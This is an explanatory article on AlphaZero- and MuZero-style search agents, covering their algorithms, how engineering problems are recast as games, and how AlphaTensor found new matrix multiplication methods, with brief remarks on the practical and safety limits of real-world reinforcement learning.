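# From Board Games to Real-World Optimization: AlphaZero- and MuZero-Style Agents and Their Safety

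## What is a game-playing search agent?

A game-playing search agent is a program that chooses its moves by looking ahead through possible sequences of play, using trained neural networks to focus on the sequences worth examining. The best-known examples are AlphaZero (2017) and MuZero (2019), both from DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), given only the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength without using the rules in its look-ahead, and also learned to play 57 Atari video games. Engineers have since applied the same design to problems other than games. How much of the design carries over to a new problem depends on how its parts fit together.

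Computer look-ahead is much older than either program. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the classic design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In this design, one function searches through future moves and another scores the positions it reaches. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way, with an evaluation function handwritten by experts. The approach worked poorly in Go, where Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, did much better. MCTS grows a tree of possible moves and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. Its original form, which *Minibal* (2026) summarises, needed no handwritten evaluation because it judged a position by playing randomised games from there and checking who won.

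AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, combined Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with neural networks that had first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used neither human games nor random playouts, though its search is still called "Monte Carlo". AlphaZero generalized AlphaGo Zero to other board games.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, uses a few basic terms that chess can illustrate. The *state* is the position plus anything else that affects the rest of the game, such as castling rights and how often the position has already occurred. An *action* is a move. The *reward* is the number that the program is trained to increase. In chess, the program receives it only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One complete game is an *episode*.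 A *policy* gives each available action a probability in each state. In the opening position, for example, a policy might push the king's pawn 60% of the time and the queen's pawn 40% of the time.

The designers have to fix the list of actions in advance. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) encodes chess moves as 4,672 options, one for each combination of 64 starting squares and 73 ways of moving from a square. Most of these are illegal in any given position, and the program sets the probabilities of the illegal moves to zero.

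AlphaZero has one neural network with two outputs. The *policy network* is the part that gives each move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth trying. The *value network* is the part that predicts the final result from the current state, as a number between −1 and +1. AlphaGo used separate networks for the two. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) merged them for AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, and playing strength rose by around 600 Elo points when they did. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games.

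### How AlphaZero picks one move

On its turn, AlphaZero makes the current position the root of a tree and runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation begins with *selection*, in which the program starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest score, choosing moves for both sides, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. *Expansion* adds that position to the tree, with a branch for every legal move. In *evaluation*, the network processes the position once and outputs move probabilities, which the program stores on the new branches, and a value, which it uses in place of the game's outcome. If the game has already ended at that position, the program uses the actual result instead. In *backup*, the program goes back along the path to the root, adding one visit to each branch and updating the branch's average with the new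 value. It flips the value's sign at alternate levels because a good position for White is a bad one for Black.

The score that governs selection is

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found so far beneath the move. The rest is an exploration bonus that grows with P, the policy network's probability for the move, and shrinks as n, the number of visits to that move, increases. N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and the constant c sets the bonus's weight relative to Q.

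If a position has three moves and 16 visits so far, and c = 1.5, then c·√N is 6 and the bonus for each move is 6·P/(1 + n).

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation explores B because the policy network gave B three times A's probability and B has had half as many visits. Suppose this simulation ends in a bad position, with a value of −0.9. After this sixth visit, B's average drops from 0.3 to 0.1 and its score falls to 0.63. C's score is now 0.72, so the following simulation explores C. With enough visits, the bonuses fade and the choice depends mainly on the averages. Researchers still use the rule in this form, for instance in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026).

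AlphaZero averages position evaluations, unlike older chess programs that use alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta search assumes best play by both sides, so the evaluation of a single position many moves ahead can become the value of the root. Neural networks occasionally misjudge a position badly, and alpha-beta search would pass the worst of these errors up to the root. Silver and colleagues suggest that such errors tend to cancel in AlphaZero, because each branch's value is a mean over many positions.

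When the simulations run out, the program chooses its move by visit count rather than Q. A high average after two visits may be a fluke, but a move collects hundreds of visits only if its average stays high. In a match, AlphaZero plays the most-visited move. During training, it picks moves at random with probability proportional to their visits, for variety. If the search in the example had stopped at 16 visits during training, it would have played A with probability 62.5%, B with 31.25% and C with 6.25%.

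### How finished games train the networks

The network starts with random weights, so its play is random at first. The program plays both sides of each game (hence *self-play*) and runs a search for every move. For each position, it records the state, the share of visits each move received (π), and the final result (z), which it fills in once the game is over. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities p closer to π and its predicted value v closer to z. In the example, the policy network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but the search put most of its visits on A. Training therefore raises the probability of A and lowers the other two, so the next search from a similar position starts from a better guess.

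For each position, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

where the sum runs over the moves a. The squared term measures the error in the predicted result. The sum, a cross-entropy, makes the total smallest when p equals π.

This loop uses no human examples. It works because a search that uses hundreds of network evaluations usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. The program could settle early on a few moves and never try the others, so during self-play AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the root, giving the noise a quarter of the total weight.

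Training takes a huge number of games. The chess version of AlphaZero in the 2017 preprint played 44 million games against itself, using 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips. Later variants can work with less search. *PolarZero* (2025), a paper on error-correcting codes, uses one called Gumbel AlphaZero, which can outperform the original when limited to a few simulations per move.

### What MuZero changed

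AlphaZero's search needs a perfect simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues list three ways it uses the rules in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019): to work out the position that follows a move, to find the legal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. A programmer can supply all of these for chess in a few pages of code. An exact simulator may not be available for an Atari game that the program sees only as pixels, or for most physical processes.

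MuZero instead uses a *learned model* made of three networks. The representation network turns the latest observations (for Atari, the last 32 screen images and accompanying actions) into a hidden state, an array of numbers. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. The search is nearly unchanged, except that the dynamics network produces each new node in the tree.

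To train the model, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds its actions through the dynamics network to predict five steps ahead. It then adjusts all three networks together to bring their predictions of reward, value and policy closer to the recorded targets. A hidden state only has to give the right predictions, so it need not resemble a chessboard or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen.

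MuZero learned chess "without the rules" in the sense that its search had no copy of the rules with which to simulate future positions. It still learned by playing real chess, in an environment that enforced the rules and scored the result, and it received the list of legal moves for the position actually on the board.

MuZero also had to handle scores of any size. In a board game Q stays within known bounds, but an Atari score has no fixed ceiling, and a large Q would outweigh the exploration bonus. MuZero therefore rescales Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree. The 2019 version does not model chance, because its dynamics network predicts a single next state, and it does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

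A learned model can be wrong, which can limit how much extra search helps. In *MuZero*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) report that playing strength in Go rose by more than 1,000 Elo when the time per move increased from 0.1 to 50 seconds, almost exactly as it did with a perfect simulator. On Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. They presume that the model was less accurate there.

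### Results in games

The 2017 preprint reported that AlphaZero lost no games in a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, at one minute per move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a fuller evaluation, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. It examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

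MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero in Go and matched it in chess and shogi. Its median score across 57 Atari games was about 20 times that of human testers. In 42 of those games it beat the previous best program, R2D2, which used no look-ahead.

### Which parts belong to the game

DeepMind trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each of three games, and the weights trained for chess were of no use for shogi. The algorithm, the network architecture and nearly all the settings stayed the same. The parts of the system that change with the game, and the parts that don't, are roughly as follows.

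| Part | In chess | In a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| States | Position, castling rights, repetitions | Replaced |
| Actions | 4,672 encoded moves | Replaced |
| Rules | How pieces move, when the game ends | Replaced; MuZero learns a substitute for its search |
| Reward | +1, 0 or −1 at the end | Replaced |
| Trained weights | Result of about 9 hours of training | Trained afresh |
| Networks as a method | Policy and value outputs | Kept |
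| Search | MCTS with the selection rule | Kept |
| Training loop | Self-play, then fitting p to π and v to z | Kept |

Some of AlphaZero's general-purpose parts are still adapted to board games. Its network takes a grid as input because boards are grids, and its designers scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves and capped the length of a game. These adjustments are small, and the parts that carry over to other problems contain nothing about checkmate and work to increase whatever reward they are given.

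A *domain swap* replaces an agent's states, actions, environment and reward but keeps its learning and search algorithm. In a computer game, the agent's action only changes data in memory. In other domains, the action may need an *actuator*, which turns the agent's output into an effect outside the computation, such as an encoder setting, a grid switch or a radar command.

People deploy these agents in several ways. In an *artifact-producing deployment*, the agent searches offline and produces a finished object, such as a piece of code or a chip layout, that is then used without the agent. In an *online-acting deployment*, the agent sends its outputs directly to a running system as it produces them. A *policy-only deployment* uses search only during training. The trained policy network then acts without search, which takes far less computation per decision.

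How much worse an agent plays without search varies a great deal. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments of Silver and colleagues, the full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone reached 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo. On Atari, by contrast, MuZero still played well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following only the policy network.

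## How is an engineering problem turned into a game?

To use AlphaZero or MuZero outside games, engineers have to describe their problem as a game. They decide what counts as a move, what the agent sees, what ends an episode, how to score the result, and what serves as the rules.

The search needs a sequence of choices, and many engineering problems, such as designing a circuit, don't start out as one. *CircuitBuilder* (2026), which applies AlphaZero-style search to arithmetic circuits, builds the circuit by adding one gate per move. *Global optimization of quantum dynamics with AlphaZero deep exploration* (Dalgaard, Motzoi and colleagues, 2019) divides the control pulse that operates a pair of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, into time slices, and the agent chooses among 60 options for each slice. The state is a matrix that describes the combined effect of the pulse so far.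 The episode ends at a fixed time, and the score is the fidelity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the result matches the intended operation.

The game's rules can come from several places. In TensorGame, which AlphaTensor played to find ways of multiplying matrices, exact mathematics determines the effect of each move. In AssemblyGame, which AlphaDev played to find sorting code, a computer determines the effect by running the program built so far. Dalgaard and colleagues used a simulator of the qubits, so their results depend on how accurately it models the physics. If nobody can write a simulator, the search can use MuZero's learned model instead, but that model still has to learn from records of the real system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points to Stochastic MuZero, which adds chance outcomes to the learned model, for systems such as wireless networks where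 the same action can have different results.

### A worked example: four jobs on two machines

Suppose a scheduler has four jobs, of sizes 5, 4, 3 and 3, and two machines, A and B, with room for 8 each. The jobs total 15 and the machines 16. The only way to fit everything is to pair the 5 with one 3 and the 4 with the other. If the jobs arrive in the order 3, 3, 4, 5, the game could look like this:

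- State: the load on each machine and the list of jobs still to come.
- Moves: put the next job on A or on B. A move is legal if the machine's load stays at 8 or below.
- End: every job has a place, or the next job fits nowhere.
- Reward: 0 until the end, then the total size of the placed jobs divided by 15.
- Rules: addition.

The machines are identical, so it doesn't matter which one gets the first job. Say it goes on A. The first real decision is where to put the second 3. A common greedy rule, best fit, puts each job on the fullest machine with room for it, so the second 3 would also go on A.

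| Next job | Loads (A, B) under best fit | Loads (A, B) with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| 3 | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |
| 4 | 6, 4 | 7, 3 |
| 5 | Fits nowhere | 7, 8 |
| Reward | 10/15 = 0.67 | 15/15 = 1 |

Look-ahead can find the better move even if the policy network gives the worse one a higher probability. Suppose the policy network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and the value network, still untrained, predicts 0.67 for every unfinished state. If the search uses AlphaZero's selection rule with c = 1.5, counts untried moves as Q = 0, and breaks ties in favour of the likelier move, the first twelve simulations go to A and the thirteenth tries B. The fifteenth reaches a complete packing, with a reward of 1. After 800 simulations, B has received about 700 visits, so training raises its probability from 0.2 towards 0.88.

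A different greedy rule, which sends each job to the emptier machine, would have solved this case. But it fails on jobs of 4, 4 and 8, where best fit succeeds. A person can check every placement of four jobs by hand, but 50 jobs on two machines have 2^50 possible assignments, about a million billion.

### No opponent

The packing game has only one player. According to *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), the only change this requires in the algorithm is that the value network predicts the agent's total reward instead of the winner.

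The agent does lose a well-matched opponent, though. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent, which Plaat describes as a curriculum that speeds up learning. Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, used the agent's own recent results to replace the opponent. Their task was to pack boxes into the smallest possible container, with a score r that reaches 1 for a perfect cube (or a perfect square, in two dimensions). The program stores the last 250 scores and finds a threshold t, such as their 75th percentile. It then trains the value network on a win or a loss, z, in place of the score:

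z = +1 if r > t or r = 1

z = −1 if r < t

z = +1 or −1 at random if r = t and r < 1

A packing that scores 0.92 is a win when the threshold is 0.90, but a loss once the agent has improved enough to push the threshold to 0.95. The random tie-break keeps the agent from winning steadily by repeating its usual score. Ranking also magnifies small differences. In the two-dimensional task with ten items, the best score was 1 and the next best was 0.96, and a value network trained on raw scores can have trouble telling these apart.

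How much ranking helped depended on the task. With 50 boxes in three dimensions, networks acting without search averaged 0.838 after training with a threshold at the 50th percentile, compared with 0.762 after training on raw scores. In two dimensions, both averaged 0.960. With search, the agent beat a greedy heuristic that minimises wasted space at each step. Gurobi, a commercial solver, found optimal packings of ten items within five minutes, but sometimes barely found a valid packing when there were more items. Laterre and colleagues made every test problem by cutting up a cube or square, so a packing without gaps always existed. They acknowledge that this biases the evaluation.

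Ranking can also count even the best possible solution as a loss if the problem is much harder than the recent ones. Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, had the agent compete with an earlier version of itself on the same problem, so that both faced the same difficulty. On route planning and job-shop scheduling, their method beat single-player versions of the algorithm while using half as many simulations. Xu (2019), in *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, instead rewrote the optimisation problem as a two-player game whose winning strategy gives the solution, but tested this only on a prototype problem with a known answer.

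### Too many actions

A search tree can practically include a branch for every legal move in chess, but not for every possible action of a simulated humanoid with 56 controls. Even with three settings per control, there are 3^56 combinations, about 5 × 10^26. Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of actions by hand, as Dalgaard and colleagues did with their 60 options.

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more general remedy called Sampled MuZero. Whenever the search adds a position to the tree, it draws a small number of actions, K, from the policy network and considers only those. The draw already favors likely actions, so the selection rule needs a correction. In the simplest version, the search replaces the network's probability with the action's share of the draws. If an action comes up in two of five draws, its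 P is 0.4.

In Go, which has 362 possible moves, sampling 50 per position came close to the strength of a full search. Sampled MuZero also learned to control the 56-control humanoid, beating earlier published results with less than a tenth of the practice. These experiments used one training run per setting. The same paper also tested the agent on a benchmark that adds problems such as delays and noise to simulated control tasks. With a simpler humanoid, the agent scored 289 at the easy setting and 1.19 at the hard one, where no other method scored above 1.40.

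### Reward only at the end

In many problems converted into games, almost every episode fails, so the agent has few successes to learn from. *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning, Genetic Algorithms and Transformers for background determination* (2025) applied a single-player AlphaZero to such a problem in particle physics. The program blocked illegal moves, but only a small fraction of the sequences of legal moves described a valid physical process.

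Synthetic problems with known solutions can help. Packing boxes into a cube is hard, but cutting a cube into boxes is easy and produces a packing problem with a known solution. Laterre and colleagues trained a comparison network on solutions made this way. It did well on small problems, but its performance dropped quickly as the number of boxes grew.

If an exact solver exists, it can label the best moves. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tests this in Connect Four and in Chomp, a game of removing squares from a board. The method adds a term to AlphaZero's training that raises the probability of the solver's moves. On a 10×11 Chomp board, the share of optimal moves rose from 47% to 100% in full games, and to 83% in randomly generated positions. In Connect Four it rose only from 79% to 85%. A solver that can label large problems quickly may make the agent unnecessary,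 so this method suits problems where labels are available only for some cases.

Designers can also reward progress along the way, but intermediate scores can mislead. In the packing example, a bonus for keeping machine B empty as long as possible would reward the greedy mistake. (Errors in the score are a large subject of their own.)

### Early transfers: chemistry and quantum control

In retrosynthesis, chemists plan how to make a molecule by working backwards. They break it into simpler molecules, then break those down, until they reach ingredients they can buy. Segler, Preuß and Waller (2017), in *Towards "AlphaChem"*, proposed treating retrosynthesis as a sequence of moves and searching it with MCTS. They later described the full system in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (2017), and *Nature* published it in March 2018. The University of Münster's *Chemical synthesis with artificial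 intelligence* compared the system's combination of tree search and neural networks to AlphaGo's.

The state is the set of molecules still needed, and a move applies a known reaction in reverse to one of them. The search succeeds when every molecule is on a list of 423,731 available ingredients. A program extracted 301,671 reaction rules from 12.4 million published reactions. The policy network, trained on the same literature, narrows these to at most 50 candidates per molecule, and another network filters out reactions that probably won't work. Because journals seldom report failures, Segler and colleagues generated 100 million artificial failed reactions to train the filter. A third, faster network plays out the rest of a route to estimate how promising a position is. The reward is 1 if the playout completes the route, partial credit if it solves only some of the molecules, and −1 if it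 solves none.

The system learned from human records, as the first AlphaGo had. Self-play was impossible because checking whether a proposed reaction works requires either a laboratory experiment or a quantum-chemical calculation, and the calculation usually takes longer than the experiment.

Segler and colleagues tested the planner on 497 molecules first reported after its training data ended. It found routes for 95% of them, in 13 seconds on average. An older search with a handwritten scoring rule solved roughly half (the paper gives both 45.6% and 55.5%). Much of the gain came from the policy network. Sampling its suggestions at random, without building a tree, solved 90%, though it took 276 seconds per molecule. In a blind test with nine molecules, 45 chemists compared routes on paper and chose the program's route over the published one 57% of the time, which was not a significant preference.

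A complete synthesis route is useful only if every reaction in it works. In *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus*, Maziarz, Tripp and colleagues (2023) note that the network proposing reactions also defines the search environment, so its bad suggestions become legal moves. In *Verification-Guided Retrosynthesis*, Shi and Zhuo (2026) measured the effect by testing a newer planner on 190 difficult molecules. The planner found complete routes for 90.5% of the molecules, but only 30.5% had a first route in which every reaction passed a check by a separate neural network. Using the checks to redirect the search raised the pass rate to 62.6%, and a later version with no limit on checks during the search reached 71.1%. The checker can also be wrong, so these pass rates are only estimates of how many routes would work in a laboratory.

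Researchers could copy AlphaZero more closely in quantum control, because a computer can simulate the trials. Dalgaard and colleagues used the same algorithm settings for three kinds of pulse and gave every method 50 hours of computing time. For pulses made of on-off signals, AlphaZero's error at the most difficult durations was less than a tenth of the best conventional method's. AlphaZero also beat GRAPE, a specialised method that follows the slope of the score, on pulses with realistic bandwidth limits. For simpler pulses, where GRAPE is strong, combining the two worked best.

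### DeepMind's aim and the problems that resist conversion

DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) described using MuZero for video compression on YouTube, where it learned by competing with its own past results. The long-term aim was one algorithm that could optimise thousands of real-world systems, though engineers could still train it separately for each system, as they had for each board game. In *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023), Google DeepMind reported further work on circuits, data centres and sorting code, but wrote that fully general tools would need many more breakthroughs.

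For some problems, running many trials is impractical. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes systems with no good simulator and only one physical copy, where a single step can take from an hour to several months. At one hour per game, AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess would take about 5,000 years to play one after another. A learned model can reduce the number of trials, but the first observations of how the system behaves must still come from the system itself.

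Other problems have no agreed score. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that the owners of a system often don't know exactly what they want to optimise, and that once an agent starts improving one measure, the owners discover others that matter. The researchers recommend reporting each component of the score, such as speed or energy use, separately because a single total hides the trade-offs.

Irreversible mistakes are harder to work around. An agent learning on physical equipment can break it, whereas losing a game of chess does no damage. Engineers can forbid states they know to be dangerous, but records of normal operation contain few accidents to learn from, and operators often leave safety limits unstated because they take them for granted. Some training methods produce a policy that respects the limits once trained but violates them during training, so engineers can use these methods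 only if they have a simulator to train in first.

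## How did AlphaTensor find new ways to multiply matrices?

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in October 2022, is an AlphaZero-style agent that searches for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. Computers multiply matrices constantly, for instance to draw graphics, simulate the weather and train neural networks, so even small savings can matter. The problem also suits a search agent better than most problems do, because AlphaTensor treats the search as a game, and any game that reaches its goal gives a provably correct method.

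### Strassen's seven multiplications

Number the entries of a 2×2 matrix A from a1 to a4, row by row, and do the same for B and for their product C. The school method computes c1 = a1b1 + a2b3 and three similar sums, which takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

| Multiplications | Entries of C |
|---|---|
| m1 = (a1 + a4)(b1 + b4) | c1 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7 |
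| m2 = (a3 + a4)b1 | c2 = m3 + m5 |
| m3 = a1(b2 − b4) | c3 = m2 + m4 |
| m4 = a4(b3 − b1) | c4 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6 |
| m5 = (a1 + a2)b4 | |
| m6 = (a3 − a1)(b1 + b2) | |
| m7 = (a2 − a4)(b3 + b4) | |

This takes 18 additions and subtractions, compared with four in the school method, so it isn't worthwhile for single numbers. It helps when a1 to a4 are large blocks of a bigger matrix, because adding two n×n blocks takes n² additions, while multiplying them by the school method takes n³ multiplications. The order of multiplication matters for matrices, but Strassen's formulas still hold for blocks because every product keeps the a's on the left and the b's on the right.

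A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Each further doubling of the size multiplies the count by seven. Multiplying two N×N matrices therefore takes about N^2.807 multiplications, where the exponent is log₂ 7 rounded to three decimal places.

Seven multiplications are the minimum for two 2×2 matrices. As *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) recounts, Winograd and Hopcroft–Kerr proved that six are not enough. For 3×3 matrices, nobody knows the minimum.

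### A multiplication method as a sum of tensors

A tensor here is a three-dimensional grid of numbers. The tensor T for 2×2 multiplication has 4 × 4 × 4 cells. The cell at position (i, j, k) contains 1 if the product a_i·b_j is a term in the sum for c_k, and 0 otherwise. The school method uses eight such products, so T has eight ones and 56 zeros.

Three lists of numbers describe each of Strassen's multiplications. The list u gives the mixture of a's, v gives the mixture of b's, and w gives the amount of the result that goes into each entry of C. For m3, they are:

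- u = (1, 0, 0, 0), because the left factor is a1.
- v = (0, 1, 0, −1), because the right factor is b2 − b4.
- w = (0, 1, 0, 1), because m3 goes into c2 and c4.

Together, these lists define another 4 × 4 × 4 grid, whose cell at (i, j, k) contains u_i × v_j × w_k. This is called a rank-one term and written u⊗v⊗w. It records exactly how much of each a_i·b_j the multiplication puts into each c_k. A method with R multiplications is therefore correct if its R rank-one terms add up to T:

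T = u⁽¹⁾⊗v⁽¹⁾⊗w⁽¹⁾ + … + u⁽ᴿ⁾⊗v⁽ᴿ⁾⊗w⁽ᴿ⁾

The rank of T is the smallest R for which this is possible. Finding the rank is easy for ordinary matrices but NP-hard for three-dimensional tensors, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

### TensorGame

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned this decomposition into a single-player game called TensorGame. The game starts with T. On each move, the player chooses the lists u, v and w, and the program subtracts u⊗v⊗w from the current tensor. The player aims to reach a tensor of zeros in as few moves as possible.

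Strassen's method is a seven-move game. Suppose the player opens with m3. The subtraction clears the 1 at (a1, b2, c2) but puts non-zero numbers in three empty cells, so the tensor now has ten non-zero cells instead of eight. The player then chooses m5, which clears two cells and fills two others. This leaves the count at ten, but every cell belonging to c2 is now zero because c2 = m3 + m5. A player who tried only to reduce the number of non-zero cells with every move would reject the opening move.

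When the tensor reaches zero, the terms the player subtracted must add up to T. The resulting method gives the right coefficient for every product a_i·b_j in every entry of C, so it works for all matrices.

Each move has a reward of −1, so a higher total means fewer multiplications. A limit on the number of moves stops a weak player from going on forever. If the tensor isn't zero by then, the program subtracts an estimate of the moves still needed from the total. To get this estimate, it cuts the tensor into slices and adds up their matrix ranks. For the 2×2 tensor before any moves, the four slices have rank 2 each, so the estimate is 8, which is the number of multiplications in the school method. The estimate is never below the true number, so the player can't gain by stalling until it reaches the limit.

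The game is difficult because there are so many possible moves. For 4×4 matrices, each of the three lists has 16 entries. If each entry can be any whole number from −2 to 2, there are 5^48 possible moves, or about 3.6 × 10^33, compared with 362 in Go. Most of the interesting cases have more than 10^12 possible moves.

### What AlphaTensor added to AlphaZero

AlphaTensor keeps AlphaZero's main loop of search and training. It can't list all the moves, so it samples a small number from the policy network, as in Sampled MuZero. The network is a transformer, like today's language models, and it produces a move piece by piece, much as they produce a sentence. Fawzi and colleagues adapted the network to tensors by making it ignore the order of rows and columns, because reordering them doesn't change the tensor's rank.

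AlphaTensor's search also uses its value network differently from AlphaZero's. The network predicts a range of results rather than just the average, and the search uses an optimistic figure from that range. This would be risky against an opponent, but TensorGame has no opponent and no chance events, and the researchers needed only the single best game.

Much of the training data came from synthetic problems with known answers, as in the box-packing experiments. The researchers built 5 million tensors by adding up random rank-one terms and trained the network to reproduce those terms. Although these random tensors have different properties from matrix multiplication tensors, training on both worked much better than training on either alone.

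AlphaTensor also used changes of basis, which rewrite T using mixtures of the matrix entries. The rank stays the same, and a program can convert any solution back. AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 random bases as well as the ordinary one, and a good solution in any of them was enough. This also partly got around the limit on coefficients, because a solution that uses only numbers from −2 to 2 in one basis may contain larger numbers once converted, which the agent could not have played directly.

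The order of the moves doesn't affect their sum, so Strassen's seven moves can be played in 5,040 orders. The search merges branches that reach the same tensor, and the program makes an extra training example from each finished game by swapping a random move with the last one.

A single AlphaTensor agent learned to find multiplication methods for every matrix size up to 5×5 by 5×5, and what it learned on one size helped with others. Training took about a week, using 64 TPU cores to train the network and 1,600 copies of the program to play games.

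### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and matched many other records. Its best-known new result is a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49 in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Unwanted terms that appear twice therefore cancel, which they wouldn't do in ordinary arithmetic. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* notes that the method is valid only where 2 equals 0.

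The 47 multiplications give an exponent in the same way as Strassen's seven. Each time the matrices become four times as wide, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 47, so matrices of width N = 4^k take 47^k multiplications. That equals N^(log₄ 47), or about N^2.7773, and Fawzi and colleagues round the exponent up to 2.778. For matrices of width 4,096, applying the method recursively over six levels takes about 10.8 billion multiplications, compared with 13.8 billion for Strassen's method and 68.7 billion for the school method.

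In ordinary arithmetic, the best methods AlphaTensor found for 4×4 matrices use 49 multiplications, the same number as Strassen's method applied twice. That was the only 49-multiplication method known before, and AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 essentially different ones. It also lowered the record for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 multiplications to 76, compared with 100 for the school method. By combining AlphaTensor's methods for small matrices, Fawzi and colleagues set records for more than 70 sizes with dimensions up to 12.

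AlphaTensor also helped researchers find a method that works for skew-symmetric matrices of any size. These are matrices that change sign when their rows and columns are swapped. AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply small ones by a list of numbers, and the researchers noticed a pattern in its solutions. They generalised the pattern and proved that (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications are enough for an n × n matrix, roughly half as many as the best earlier method used.

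In 2024 a successor called AlphaTensor-Quantum applied the same kind of game to quantum circuits. It searches for equivalent circuits with fewer T gates, which require especially large resources on error-corrected quantum computers, and it beat earlier methods on a range of standard circuits. The New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis was therefore too harsh in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) when he wrote that AlphaTensor was a "dead end" that DeepMind could not extend beyond its original problems.

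### The 4×4 record since 2022

AlphaTensor's records soon had competition from a simpler method. Within days of its publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced its 96 multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 to 95. They then developed flip-graph search, which starts from a method that works and makes small random changes that keep it correct. If two rank-one terms share a factor u, the program can use the identity

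u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w)

The search needs no neural network. Each flip replaces two terms with two different ones, so the number of terms stays the same. But after many flips, two terms sometimes share two factors, and the program can merge them into one.

For 4×4 matrices outside arithmetic modulo 2, the first improvement on 49 multiplications came in 2025 from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the better ones. It found a method with 48 multiplications that uses complex numbers. Flip-graph search could not have moved from this solution to another. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) proves that a family of 48-term methods allows no flips.

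Davis doubted that the 48-multiplication method was worth much in practice. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers the true count could be anywhere from 50 to 144. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic resolved this objection in 2025 by publishing an equivalent method that uses only fractions. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of an online catalogue, now presents this version. The method requires dividing by 2, which is impossible in arithmetic modulo 2, so it can't replace AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method.

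Another objection is that people could already multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications in the 1960s. Shmuel Winograd's method relies on an identity for a sum of two products:

x1y1 + x2y2 = (x1 + y2)(x2 + y1) − x1x2 − y1y2

Each of the 16 entries in the product needs two mixed multiplications, which makes 32. The products x1x2 depend only on a row of the first matrix and the products y1y2 only on a column of the second, so the program can compute them once and reuse them. Each set adds 8 multiplications, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 for numbers that can be divided by 2.

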